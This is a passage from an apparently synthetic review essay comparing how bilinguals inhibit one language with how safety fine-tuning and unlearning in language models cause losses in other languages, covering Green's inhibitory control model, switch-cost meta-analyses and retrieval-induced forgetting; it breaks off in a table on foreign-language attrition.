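# Suppression in One Language and Loss in Related Languages: Bilingual Minds and Language Models Compared

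## What is being compared, and what would count as a resemblance?

People who speak two languages can keep to one for hours without the other breaking in, an ability psychologists call bilingual language control. Many psychologists think it works partly by inhibition, which means actively making a competing word or language less available so that the speaker can use another. Companies also train suppression into large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests (safety fine-tuning), and researchers have tried to make models lose chosen facts (unlearning). Suppression in both bilinguals and models can have side effects, sometimes in a different language. This resemblance may be only superficial.

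For the human case, Wolna, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production*, asked native speakers of Polish to name pictures in a brain scanner. In one session they named 55 pictures in English and then 55 new ones in Polish. In the other session both blocks were in Polish. The second block was therefore the same task in the same native language, and only the preceding five minutes differed. In such experiments, speakers often name pictures more slowly, or make more errors, in their native language after using their second. Psychologists call this the L2 (second-language) after-effect, and it is usually modest. De Bruin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual language control during single-language production*, had Mandarin speakers list members of a category, such as animals, for a minute. They produced an average of 13.8 Mandarin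 words when they did Mandarin first and 13.0 when they did it after English, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their English, however, improved from 8.2 words to 9.2 when it came second.

For the machine case, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, took an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and trained it to refuse again using only English examples. The training worked beyond English too. In Slovak, the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 62% to under 4%. But the model also answered in the wrong language more often. The share of German questions it answered in German fell from 88.1% to 44.6%, and for Slovak the figure fell from 73.8% to 23.4%. Spanish stayed at 99.9%, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed almost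 no loss in any language. The original Llama, with its refusals intact, answered Slovak questions in Slovak 99.9% of the time, so removing the refusals had already made the model less likely to answer in Slovak before the English training began.

### How one system holds several languages

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. A multilingual model is trained this way on text in many languages. The languages share one set of weights, with none reserved in advance for any language, though some weights may end up mattering more for one language than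 another.

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, showed this sharing in small language models. They trained sixteen models, each on one language for 64,000 steps and then for another 64,000 on either a second language alone or a mixture of the two. English was always one of the pair, and the other was Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. They then tested the models with a method from psycholinguistics, which has found that people who have just met a sentence like "the cook shows a hat to the boxer" are more likely to use that construction themselves, even in their other language. The models had the same tendency, most reliably when the second sentence was in English. In the model trained on English and then on a mixture of English and Dutch, it appeared as early as 600 steps after Dutch was added. This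 would be hard to explain if the network represented the two grammars separately.

Fine-tuning carries on the nudging with a smaller, selected set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning each example is a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. In preference training each example has two answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a common method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tries to make the following quantity small for each example:

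−log σ( β × ( log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ) )

Here x is the prompt, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model should stay to its starting point. The formula favors raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In the Llama experiment, the chosen answer was always a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply, and there were 2,889 such pairs in English. The formula compares the model with the frozen copy only on the training prompts, so if those are all in English, the weights can shift in ways that disrupt German answers, and the formula will not measure that change.

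Catastrophic forgetting is the severe loss of an earlier ability when a model is trained on something new. It happened to half of the small bilingual models. After their training moved wholly to the second language, their surprisal on first-language text (a measure of how improbable a model rates real sentences) rose sharply and stayed high. The models that continued training on both languages did not show this loss, so removing the first language from the training data caused the damage, and adding the second did little harm by itself. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) likewise reports little evidence that training small models on two languages degrades the first.

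A bilingual person's languages are not kept separate either. *Sub-Lexical Processing of Chinese–English Bilinguals* describes an experiment by the psychologists Viorica Marian and Michael Spivey, in which Russian–English bilinguals heard instructions in English while looking at a set of objects. When the target was a shovel, they also looked at a balloon, because the Russian word for balloon, "sharik", starts with a similar sound, even though no one had spoken Russian. *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States*, a review of such work by Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2021), concludes that words from both languages become active even when the two use different scripts, or when one is spoken and the other signed. According to *Language Contact in Bilingual Brains*, a bilingual can turn a language down but never off. In Green's inhibitory control model, the best-known account of how this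 happens, general-purpose mental processes outside the language system turn the language down.

### Which competence, and related in what way?

"The model got worse at German" could mean that it lost facts it used to produce in German, that its German deteriorated, or that it stopped choosing German when it should. One can happen without the others. After the English-only training, the clearest damage to Llama was in its choice of language. It scored 53.8% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in German, compared with 53.4% before. Another model graded its answers to fifty everyday writing tasks per language, and average fluency did not fall. Grades for correctness did fall in the less-resourced languages, from about 2.1 to 1.1 out of 5, though an answer in the wrong language might earn a low grade for that reason alone.

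Other evidence also suggests that choosing which language to use is a separate ability. *SASFT* (2025) describes patterns of internal activity in language models that go with particular languages. Strengthening the pattern for Chinese made a model slip into Chinese, and weakening such patterns reduced the slips. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) links forgetting in translation models partly to how a model is told which language to use, with less forgetting when it gets ordinary written instructions than when it gets a special code.

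The comparison is complicated because the two problems differ. The Polish speaker picks the right language but is slow to find the word, while Llama finds words easily but picks the wrong language. Bilinguals rarely make that mistake, according to Salig and colleagues.

"Related languages" is equally ambiguous. Two languages can be close by family (descent from a common ancestor), script, or grammar. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts, while Polish and Hungarian both use the Latin alphabet but come from different families. English and Greek are both Indo-European, but they have different alphabets, and Greek marks the passive with a verb ending where English uses "is" and a participle. Script matters more to a model than to a listener, since languages with different alphabets have hardly any tokens in common. Three results from the Llama experiment show no simple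 relationship between relatedness and loss. German, the closest relative of English by family among the eleven other languages, lost about half of its right-language answers. Spanish lost none, and Slovak, a much more distant relative, lost more than German.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that suppression in one language lowers performance in related languages. The second is that when safety fine-tuning or unlearning causes this loss in a model, the loss follows the same pattern as a bilingual's loss from inhibiting a language and has a comparable cause. The first part could be true and the second false if suppression spreads between a model's languages for reasons unrelated to inhibition. If the first part is false, there is little loss in models to compare with the loss in bilinguals.

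Even the two opening cases differ in what was suppressed. On the inhibition account, the Polish speaker's Polish got worse because the speaker had suppressed Polish itself. Llama's training suppressed helpful answers to harmful English requests, and the model's trouble sticking to German was a by-product. A closer human parallel would be someone who practises declining certain questions in English and then cannot stick to German, but psychologists have not reported such a case.

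Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis directly, and the nearest studies compare other things. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) looks at words that Dutch and English spell alike. When such words have different meanings, human readers are slower or show no difference, whereas the words were easier for the models to process if both languages shared a single entry for them. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) applies the theory of interference in human memory to items competing within a prompt, where no weights change. *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019) compares memory inhibition in psychology with computer science but does not cover refusal training. Multilink, a computer model of bilingual word retrieval, does contain inhibition, but *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours* (2020) explains that its builders added it by hand. Nobody built inhibition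 into Llama, so a claim that Llama has it would need evidence.

The evidence therefore comes from two literatures that seldom cite each other. Studies of people mostly measure naming times and errors, while studies of language models mostly report benchmark percentages. Even the research on people is poorly connected. Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science*, complain that research on language learning and research on memory developed separately, although both study forgetting.

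### Five tests

It is easy to find a resemblance after seeing the results, so the criteria should come first.

1. Is suppression stronger against stronger competitors? If speakers inhibit whatever threatens to intrude, the dominant language should need the most holding back and should pay the most afterwards. The L2 after-effect does tend to be larger in people whose two languages are further apart in strength, though Salig and colleagues also cite critics of the general claim. A model passes if the languages or answers it produces most readily take the greatest loss. It fails if the weak ones do. This is probably the most telling of the five, because ordinary overwriting gives no reason to expect the strongest to suffer most.

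2. Does harm grow with relatedness? The answer has to specify family, script or grammar, and it has to allow for the amount of training data, since a language with little data may be fragile whatever its relatives. For people, Mickan and colleagues treat the matter as open. The small bilingual models point the other way from the hypothesis: when English was the first language, they forgot least of it after switching to Dutch and most after switching to Greek. But that was wholesale retraining, with nothing singled out for suppression.

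3. Is the loss one of access and not of storage? People relearn foreign words they seem to have forgotten faster than they learn new ones, and they often recognise words they cannot produce, so the memory must have survived in some form. A model passes if a changed prompt or a very little training brings the ability back, faster than in a model that never had it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* offers one way this could work. It suggests that fine-tuning biases a model's guess about which task it faces, and in an artificial setting, making a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data recovered some of the missing ability. A pass here would be weak evidence on its own, since forgetting can leave traces without any inhibition.

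4. Does the loss fade without retraining? The L2 after-effect lasts at least five minutes. In an experiment that Mickan and colleagues describe, Dutch speakers learned Spanish words and then practised half of them in Dutch or English. A week later they were still slower at producing those words in Spanish. How such effects end is harder to say, because people go on using their languages in the meantime. A model's weights stay exactly as training left them, so waiting can do nothing. The only fair version of the test is whether the loss lifts during use, for instance after several exchanges in Slovak.

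5. Does the loss come from drawing on a limited shared resource? In the scanner, naming pictures in Polish after English raised activity in a brain network that works harder on almost any demanding task, and not detectably in the language network. The difference between the two networks narrowly missed significance (p = .058), so the contrast is suggestive at best. For models the obvious candidate is capacity, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did keep its languages where the smaller one lost them. Yet it also started out undamaged, which the smaller one did not. Capacity is also room for storing things, whereas mental control is effort that a speaker spends from moment to moment. To pass, a model would have to show more than that small networks break more easily: the loss would have to grow when something else competes for the same resource.

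## How do bilinguals keep one language out of the way of the other?

The comparison between bilinguals and language models depends heavily on the Inhibitory Control model, which the psychologist David Green published in 1998. If people can keep their languages apart without inhibiting either one, a language model's losses cannot resemble the effects of bilingual inhibition.

### Green's model, step by step

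Suppose a Chinese speaker sees a picture of a chair and has to name it in English. The goal of speaking English strengthens a task schema, Green's term for a routine that does a particular job, in this case naming pictures in English. The speaker also has a schema for naming pictures in Chinese, and the English schema, now stronger, suppresses it.

Meanwhile, the picture brings to mind the idea of a chair, which activates a word in each language, "chair" and "yizi". Green proposed that the competition is between lemmas, the mental entries that link a word's meaning to its grammar and sound. Each lemma has a language tag. The English schema lowers the activation of active lemmas with a Chinese tag, which leaves "chair" as the strongest candidate, and the speaker says it.

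Green called this inhibition reactive because it starts only after a wrong word has become active. *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* (2026) describes its strength as proportional to the activation of the competitor. Suppose Chinese words start at 10 units of activation and English words at 4, and inhibition removes half of the competing language's activation. Speaking English then removes 5 units from Chinese, while speaking Chinese removes only 2 from English. If the inhibition has not worn off by the next picture, a speaker switching back to Chinese has to overcome a larger loss than one switching back to English. Switching into the stronger language should therefore be harder, which is not what most people would guess. Because the next picture usually shows a different object, the prediction also requires that inhibition affects Chinese words generally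 and not only "yizi".

Halving both languages still leaves Chinese ahead, though. For Chinese to become slower than English overall, the speaker would have to suppress it more strongly and for longer. Psychologists call this proactive control. *What about proactive language control?* (Declerck, 2019) defines reactive control as a response to interference that has already disrupted the choice of a word, and proactive control as a precaution against interference that the speaker expects. A bilingual talking to a friend who speaks only English might suppress Chinese for the whole conversation, whether or not a Chinese word is about to interfere. Green's schemas could do this too, since a speaker can set one up in advance.

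Green's model is about speaking, and in a reply to commentators, *Schemas, tags and inhibition* (2003), he acknowledged that he had glossed over how people recognise words. Declerck's review suggests that this omission matters less than it might, because people who only read words in two languages rarely show the signs of proactive control that speakers show.

### From response times to a switch cost

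In the standard experiment, people name pictures in whichever language a cue indicates. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *The Interplay Between Language Form and Concept During Language Switching*, tested 39 young Chinese adults who had started learning English at school between nine and twelve. They could list about 21 animals per minute in Chinese and 14.5 in English, so Chinese was clearly their dominant language.

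Each trial began with a cross on the screen for 300 milliseconds (ms). A line drawing then appeared inside a coloured frame, and the colour told the participant whether to name it in Chinese or English. Timing stopped when a microphone detected the participant's voice. Each language had two colours, and the colour changed on every trial, so a colour change alone could not explain slower responses on switch trials. Participants first completed blocks in one language, then four mixed blocks in which the language changed on half of the trials.

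The switch cost is the average naming time on trials where the language has just changed, minus the average on trials where it has stayed the same. The asymmetry is the switch cost for the dominant language minus the switch cost for the weaker one. For example, some pictures followed a related picture, such as a table after a chair. Participants named these in Chinese, their dominant language, in 862 ms if they had just spoken Chinese and in 942 ms if they had just spoken English, a switch cost of 80 ms. They named them in English in 831 ms after speaking English and in 862 ms after speaking Chinese, a switch cost of 31 ms. The asymmetry is 80 − 31 = 49 ms, in the direction that Green's model predicts.

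Zhang and colleagues also used repeated and unrelated pictures, and there the sums come out differently:

| Previous picture | Chinese, same language → switch | Cost | English, same language → switch | Cost | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 724 → 861 | 137 | 731 → 861 | 130 | 7 |
| Related | 862 → 942 | 80 | 831 → 862 | 31 | 49 |
| Unrelated | 920 → 965 | 45 | 864 → 918 | 54 | −9 |

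The average asymmetry is about 16 ms. The values of 7 ms and −9 ms may well be noise, but with values this spread out, an experimenter could easily find an asymmetry or miss it.

The same experiment shows another effect, reversed language dominance, more clearly. In the opening single-language blocks, participants named pictures in 729 ms in Chinese and 810 ms in English. In the mixed blocks, they took 879 ms in Chinese and 844 ms in English, so Chinese went from 81 ms faster to 35 ms slower. Researchers usually treat this reversal as a sign of proactive control and the asymmetry in switch costs as a sign of reactive control. Difficulty with switching cannot fully explain the reversal, because Chinese was also slower on most trials where the language had not changed, as the table shows for related and unrelated pictures.

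### A striking result that did not hold up well

*Bilingual Language Switching in Naming* (Meuter and Allport, 1999) made the asymmetry famous. Bilinguals named numerals in their first or second language, in an unpredictable order. They were slower whenever the language changed, and slower when switching from their second language to their first than from their first to their second. Inhibition explained this asymmetry well. However, the participants did not show reversed dominance, in which people are slower overall in their first language, although each completed more than 900 trials.

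Costa and Santesteban (2004), in *Lexical access in bilingual speech production*, then asked whether the asymmetry depends on skill. In their first experiment, Spanish speakers learning Catalan and Korean speakers learning Spanish showed the asymmetry again. Highly proficient speakers of Spanish and Catalan slowed equally when switching in either direction. Green's model can explain that, since two equally strong languages should need equal inhibition. But the highly proficient bilinguals also slowed equally when switching between their dominant language and a much weaker third one, where the model predicts a large asymmetry. Costa and Santesteban concluded that very skilled bilinguals may stop relying on inhibition and instead consider only words from the language they intend to speak.

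Later results cast doubt even on this division between learners and experts. *Language Dominance and Sociolinguistic Experience Are Related to Language Control* lists several studies that support it and several others that found equal switch costs in people with one clearly dominant language. Some experiments have found the asymmetry reversed. In *Multilingualism at the Market* (2024), a virtual-reality study of Dutch speakers of English, the switch costs were equal in the first experiment. In the second, there was a cost for switching into English but not into Dutch.

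*The influence of prediction on bilingual language production* (2025) reports the same reversed pattern in two experiments, with a larger switch cost in the second language. It suggests that speakers may inhibit their first language strongly for the whole session, which makes the second temporarily dominant, so that it needs more inhibition on each trial. This could be right, but it means that inhibition can explain a larger cost in either language. Equal costs can also be attributed to speakers' proficiency in both languages, so the asymmetry is a weak test of the theory. Bobb and Wodniecka (2013) had already concluded that switch costs may not be the most reliable measure of inhibition.

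### What 73 studies add up to

Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, combined 73 published studies, including the one by Zhang and colleagues. Many studies had several groups or conditions, which gave 239 sets of results. Each set contained four average response times: the dominant and the weaker language, each with and without a switch. The researchers fitted this equation to the averages, with further terms that allow studies to differ:

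RT = β₀ + β₁D + β₂T + β₃(D × T)

RT is response time. D is −1 for the dominant language and +1 for the weaker one, and T is −1 when the language stays the same and +1 when it switches. A switch raises T by 2, so the average switch cost is 2β₂. By the same reasoning, the dominant language is slower by −2β₁, and the asymmetry in switch costs is −4β₃.

The analysis was Bayesian, which means that it combined a starting assumption about each effect with the data. The result for each effect is a best estimate and a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right. In milliseconds, the estimates come to the following:

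| Effect | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Switch cost, averaged over both languages | 54 | 43 to 65 |
| Extra switch cost for the dominant language | 12 | −11 to 34 |
| Slowing of the dominant language relative to the weaker one | 9 | −3 to 21 |

Switch costs are therefore real. The other two effects are in the direction that inhibition predicts, but both intervals include zero. Dropping the asymmetry from the equation barely changed its fit. Gade and colleagues concluded that neither effect is robust enough to test theories with. The intervals are still compatible with a modest asymmetry of 20 or 30 ms, so the analysis did not establish a general effect but does not rule one out.

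They also looked for conditions under which the effects would appear more clearly. The balance between the two languages made no clear difference to the asymmetry, though most of the studies had relied on people's ratings of their own ability. Limiting the analysis to experiments with cues did not make the effects clearer either. Under the theory, the asymmetry should be strongest when people have no time to prepare, yet its interval still included zero in experiments where the cue came less than 120 ms before the picture.

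Reversed dominance did appear in that last group, where the dominant language was about 18 ms slower, with an interval from 4 to 32 ms. The original article reported no such effect, but Gade and colleagues published a *Correction* (2021) two months later, after a reader noticed the mistake. One positive result among several analyses could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people rely more on holding back the dominant language when they cannot predict a switch.

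If one mechanism caused both effects, they might also rise and fall together. Across the 239 sets of results, the dominant language's switch cost correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with how much slower that language was (r = −.12, p = .07).

### The case for a baseline

If bilinguals respond 80 ms faster in their dominant language than in their other language when each is used alone, but only 10 ms faster when the two are mixed, the dominant language has lost most of its advantage. Gade and colleagues' main analysis would still count this result as evidence against reversed dominance. Declerck had pointed out in 2019 that reversal is just the far end of a continuum, and that comparing each language in mixed blocks with the same language on its own would be more informative.

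Goldrick and Gollan (2023), in *Inhibitory control of the dominant language*, compared single-language and mixed blocks using the studies in the meta-analysis that had included both. Gade and colleagues had run a similar side analysis and found no effect, but Goldrick and Gollan checked its data against the original papers and found errors in 10 of the 41 sets of results. They corrected these, separated switch from non-switch trials, and took logarithms of the response times to reduce the influence of a few very slow averages. They estimated that people named pictures in single-language blocks in 793 ms in the dominant language and 832 ms in the weaker one, compared with 911 and 886 ms in mixed blocks. The interval for this change in relative speed excluded zero. Putting the errors back left the result about the same.

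The result depended on using logarithms. With plain milliseconds the interval included zero, which Goldrick and Gollan attribute to the skewed times. The starting assumption may explain it better. Gade and colleagues' analysis had assumed that each coefficient probably lies within about 20 ms of zero, but in Goldrick and Gollan's equation the coefficient is the whole change, around 64 ms on the estimates above. If Goldrick and Gollan kept that assumption when they analysed plain milliseconds, it would have pulled their estimate most of the way to zero regardless of the data. The millisecond result would then not count against their conclusion.

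Their firmest finding is that mixing languages slows the dominant one more than the weaker one. In 78% of the 41 sets, the dominant language did worse relative to the weaker one in mixed blocks than in single-language blocks. It is less certain that the dominant language ends up slower outright. In the mixed blocks alone, it was about 3% slower than the weaker one, but the interval just reached zero. They also found no asymmetry in switch costs, which agrees with Gade and colleagues. In about a third of the sets, the supposedly dominant language was not faster even on its own, so some researchers may have mislabelled it or measured it badly.

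The baseline also resolves an apparent contradiction about who inhibits most. In *Which bilinguals reverse language dominance and why?*, Declerck, Kleinman and Gollan (2020) studied more than 400 bilinguals and measured dominance with an objective test. In mixed blocks, the more balanced speakers showed the larger reversal. This seems to contradict Green's account, because someone with one very strong language should have more to inhibit. But balanced speakers start with almost no gap between their languages, so a little inhibition is enough to reverse it. According to Goldrick and Gollan, a comparison with single-language blocks showed the opposite pattern, with less balanced speakers losing more of the dominant language's advantage. This is about the best evidence that bilinguals pass the first of the five tests, although speakers with a larger advantage also have more to lose. A fair test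 of language models would also need to compare each language with its own score before the suppression.

Goldrick and Gollan also looked for the effect in connected speech. They had 48 students who had grown up with Spanish read aloud paragraphs that kept switching between English and Spanish. Readers sometimes say a word's translation by mistake, such as "pero" for "but". The students made 607 such slips, and made them more often when the printed word was English, which they now knew better than Spanish. Most slips came where the text changed language, but the pattern also held elsewhere in paragraphs written mainly in Spanish. In those paragraphs, 37.5% of the students slipped at least once on an English word that did not follow a switch, against 16.7% on a Spanish one, even though there were fewer English words to get wrong. In paragraphs written mainly in English, the error rates for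 such words did not differ reliably between the languages.

Hardly any of these studies examine whether closely related languages need more control, which is the second of the five tests. Declerck describes three experiments in which people classified written words. Mixing French with English did not impair performance in two of them, but mixing French with Spanish did in the third. The French and Spanish number words included more cognates (words with a shared origin and a similar form), which may have made it harder to keep the languages apart. However, Santesteban and Costa, in *On the role of cognate words in language switching performance*, found that switching languages impaired Spanish–Catalan bilinguals' performance by similar amounts whether or not the words were cognates. These studies cover too few language pairs to show much about relatedness in general.

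### Could people manage without inhibition?

The simplest alternative to inhibition is that speakers activate the language they want more strongly instead of suppressing the other. A Chinese speaker in a mixed block would give English extra activation throughout, and if the boost were large enough, English would overtake Chinese. This is hard to distinguish from inhibition using response times alone, because under both accounts they depend on the difference in activation between the two languages. Goldrick and Gollan object that people who could boost a weak language at will ought to do so when speaking only that language, where it should be easier. They add that such people should also be able to boost rare words in their native language, but cannot. The objection is reasonable, but the inhibition account has a similar gap. Goldrick and Gollan say that speakers overshoot when trying to make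 both languages equally available, but they leave open why only some people do.

Activation could also carry over from one trial to the next. If English is the speaker's weaker language, producing an English word takes a large boost in activation. If some of that boost remains when the next picture appears, English will still compete with Chinese when the speaker needs Chinese. Producing a word in the stronger language takes a smaller boost, so less activation carries over. This predicts the same asymmetry as Green's model, and Goldrick and Gollan accept that it explains the asymmetry without inhibition.

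An experiment with three languages can test whether speakers inhibit one language or only boost the other. Suppose someone names pictures in German, then Turkish, then German again. On Green's account, the speaker inhibited German to name the picture in Turkish, so the second German word should be slower than the German word in the sequence English, Turkish, German. If the speaker had only boosted German the first time, a trace of the boost should make the second German word faster. Several studies have found that it is slower. Psychologists call this the n−2 repetition cost, because the language is the same as it was two trials earlier. Gade and colleagues left such experiments out of their meta-analysis, but they regard them as more convincing evidence of inhibition than either effect they studied. Declerck and Koch are more cautious. In *The concept of inhibition in bilingual control*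 (2023), they include the n−2 cost among four supposed signs of inhibition that need more empirical work.

Other theories deny that the languages compete. Costa and Santesteban proposed that a skilled bilingual can set a separate threshold for each language, so that a Chinese word, for example, would need more activation than an English one before the speaker could choose it. Goldrick and Gollan reply that raising a unit's threshold in a neural network is mathematically the same as giving it a constant negative input, which is a form of inhibition. They add that reversed dominance also occurs in less skilled speakers, whom the theory was not meant to cover.

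Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza proposed a more radical version in 2021. They argue that an active Chinese word does not slow the retrieval of an English one. When the task allows both answers, both words become ready for pronunciation, and the speaker loses time deciding between them. The delay is greatest for words that are ready early, which are mostly words in the dominant language. Goldrick and Gollan read this as explaining why the dominant language loses its speed advantage in mixed blocks, but not why it would become slower than the other language. The dispute therefore depends on this full reversal, which is the less certain of the two effects in the pooled response times but is better supported by slips in reading aloud.

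Some findings are also hard to explain by a last-moment decision between two prepared answers. In *Asymmetrical switch costs in bilingual language production induced by reading words*, Peeters and colleagues (2014) had French speakers read a word and then name a picture. The naming language stayed the same throughout a block, so only one answer was permissible. People still named pictures more slowly in French after reading an English word than after reading a French one, while naming in English showed no such effect. *Adaptive language control between comprehension and production in bilinguals* (2026) reports a similar result with spoken words, with a 44 ms switch cost in the dominant language but no cost when both languages were averaged. Carry-over could explain these results as well as inhibition can, since the English word might have stayed active.

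Another account, which Oppenheim and colleagues developed in 2010 for speakers of a single language, resembles what happens to a language model in training. Each time someone retrieves a word, the links from its meaning to that word become slightly stronger, and the links to other words that were active at the same time become slightly weaker. For a bilingual, saying "chair" would make "yizi" a little harder to retrieve next time, even though nothing had inhibited it while the person was speaking. Goldrick and Gollan accept that such learning could shrink the dominant language's lead, but they doubt that it could reverse the lead in experiments that use both languages equally often. They point to computer modelling by Lowry and colleagues that supports a combination of learning and inhibition.

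Under many standard learning rules, more active competitors lose more strength. The dominant language would then lose the most, as in Green's model. This makes the first of the five tests less informative, because a network that learned this way could pass it without inhibiting anything.

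## Does holding back one language cause later forgetting?

Green's inhibition account and Oppenheim and colleagues' learning account both imply that speaking one language could make words in the other harder to find for some time afterwards. Switch costs are little help in testing this because they measure only the effect on naming the next picture. Memory researchers have studied a similar but longer-lasting effect since the 1990s, though mostly with word lists in a single language.

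### How recalling one word can hurt another

In an experiment by Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), people studied pairs of a category and one of its members, such as fruit–apple, fruit–banana and animal–cat. They then practised recalling half the members of half the categories, using cues such as "fruit–ap__". Twenty minutes later, they tried to recall everything they had studied.

People recalled about 74% of the words they had practised, such as apple. They recalled about 49% of the words from categories they had not practised, such as cat, which is the baseline because it shows how much people forget anyway. But they recalled only about 38% of the unpractised words from practised categories, such as banana. People had studied banana just as they had studied cat, but practising apple had made banana harder to recall. This drop of about 11 percentage points below the baseline is called retrieval-induced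 forgetting.

The forgetting affected mainly common members of a category and very few rare ones. This would be expected if inhibition were the cause, because common fruits are more likely to come to mind when someone is trying to think of a different fruit. It is also the pattern checked for in the first of the five tests.

On the inhibition account, "fruit–ap__" brings banana to mind as well as apple, and people suppress banana to get to apple. Some of that suppression remains at the final test. Other explanations assume that nothing happens to the memory of banana itself. One is blocking, in which apple comes to mind so readily after practice that people keep thinking of it and never get to banana. Interference is similar, but depends on how strongly a cue is linked to each of its answers. Suppose "fruit" has a link of strength 5 to apple and another of strength 5 to banana, and the chance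 of recalling banana is its share of the total, 5/10. If practice raises the link to apple to 15, banana's share falls to 5/20, although its own link is still 5. A change of context may also explain the forgetting. When people see "fruit" at the final test, they may think back to the practice session, where banana never came up, whereas for animals they can only think back to the original list.

Strengthening apple without recalling it usually does not make people forget banana, although it should if blocking or interference were the whole explanation. According to Hulbert and Anderson (2020), in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, the forgetting mostly disappears if people reread fruit–apple instead of recalling apple. Forgetting can also occur when the practice questions have no possible answer, so that people have nothing to strengthen. In many experiments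 it persists when the final test uses a new cue. After practising food–bread, for example, people have trouble recalling cherry from "red–c__", although "red" should not make them think of bread. However, Camp, Pecher and Schmidt (2007) reported no retrieval-induced forgetting with cues of this type.

In Hulbert and Anderson's first experiment, 32 students learned pairs such as moss–north, and then learned a new partner for the same word, moss–damp. They practised recalling "damp" up to 12 more times. Afterwards they were worse at recalling "north", even from a cue unrelated to moss. In the second experiment, some students only reread moss–damp, and their forgetting did not extend to unrelated cues. These results fit inhibition much better than blocking.

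Anderson helped to develop the inhibition account, and reviewers with less of a stake in it are more cautious. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (Nair and Reddy, 2026) describes the mechanism as still under debate. Nair and Reddy report an experiment in which two competing memories depended on opposite halves of the brain. While people recalled one memory, certain brain waves that often accompany inhibition grew stronger over the half that held the other, and the increase predicted how much people later forgot. But Nair and Reddy point out that these waves are not unique to inhibition.

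### Naming in Spanish, then recalling in English

For a bilingual, the idea of a snake is a cue for two words, much as "fruit" is a cue for apple and banana. Retrieving the Spanish word several times might therefore make the English one harder to recall. Levy, McVeigh and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Inhibiting Your Native Language* with native English speakers who had taken at least a year of college Spanish. The students named pictures in Spanish, some of them up to ten times. The researchers then tested recall of the English words using rhymes as clues, such as "break" for "snake", because showing the pictures again might bring back the Spanish word and so block the English one.

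After repeatedly naming a picture in Spanish, the students were less likely to produce its English name when given the rhyme. But a test of meaning found that the concepts were easier to access than before. Levy and colleagues concluded that the students had inhibited only the sound of the English word. Students whose English was much more fluent than their Spanish forgot more, which also fits the first of the five tests. In *A New Language Barrier*, the Association for Psychological Science presented the finding as evidence that people lose words in their native language through active inhibition and not simply through using them less.

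Four years later, *Is retrieval-induced forgetting behind the bilingual disadvantage in word production?* (Runnqvist and Costa, 2011) repeated the experiment with several groups of bilinguals. Participants first saw drawings labeled in their weaker language, then named three-quarters of them in either that language or their native one. The final test again used rhymes. This time, people recalled native words better if they had named the picture in the weaker language than if they had not named it at all. Runnqvist and Costa concluded that speaking a second language protects memory for the first.

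The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Naming a picture of a snake in Spanish makes the idea of a snake more active, which should make the English word easier to recall, but it may also suppress the English sound, which should make the word harder to recall. A rhyme is supposed to test only the sound. But people who have just named fifty pictures may well think back to them when looking for a word that rhymes with "break", and then the more active idea will help. A small difference in how people approach the test could therefore determine whether it shows a loss or a gain.

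How closely people connect the two words may also matter. Hulbert and Anderson note that retrieval-induced forgetting disappears when people link the competing items in memory. Fluent bilinguals link a word and its translation very closely. Or people may silently say the English word while naming the picture in Spanish, which would amount to practising it. *Bilinguals implicitly name objects in both their languages*, a study of brain responses, takes its title from this idea.

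The original result may also have been a fluke. Levy and colleagues reported more forgetting with more repetitions, but how often bilinguals name pictures in their weaker language does not seem to affect how fast they later name them in their dominant one. That would make sense if speakers control a translation once, when the word first comes up, and the effect does not build up. In any case, two nearly identical experiments with opposite results are weak evidence that naming things in a second language makes people forget their first.

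### Forgetting a foreign language

The evidence is much better for words in a foreign language. In *Between-language competition as a driving force in foreign language attrition*, Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer (2020) taught 40 Spanish words to each of 43 Dutch speakers who also knew English well. They chose words that the person could neither produce nor recognise beforehand and that did not resemble their Dutch or English translations. Participants saw each word at least ten times and had learned 95% of the words by the end of the session.

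The next day, 23 participants worked on half of the same words in English, and the other 20 did so in Dutch. They completed each word from its first syllable, then named its picture four times, and then decided four times whether its name contained a particular letter. After 20 minutes of unrelated tasks, they named all 40 pictures in Spanish, and they did so again about a week after the first session.

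On the day of the practice, people got 10% of the Spanish sounds wrong in words they had practised in another language, compared with 4% in the other words. The table shows how many milliseconds slower they were at naming pictures in Spanish than at the end of the first day.

| Practice language | When tested | Words practised in that language | Other words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Same day | 763 | 91 | 672 |
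| Dutch | Same day | 357 | 155 | 202 |
| English | A week after learning | 944 | 673 | 271 |
| Dutch | A week after learning | 790 | 548 | 242 |

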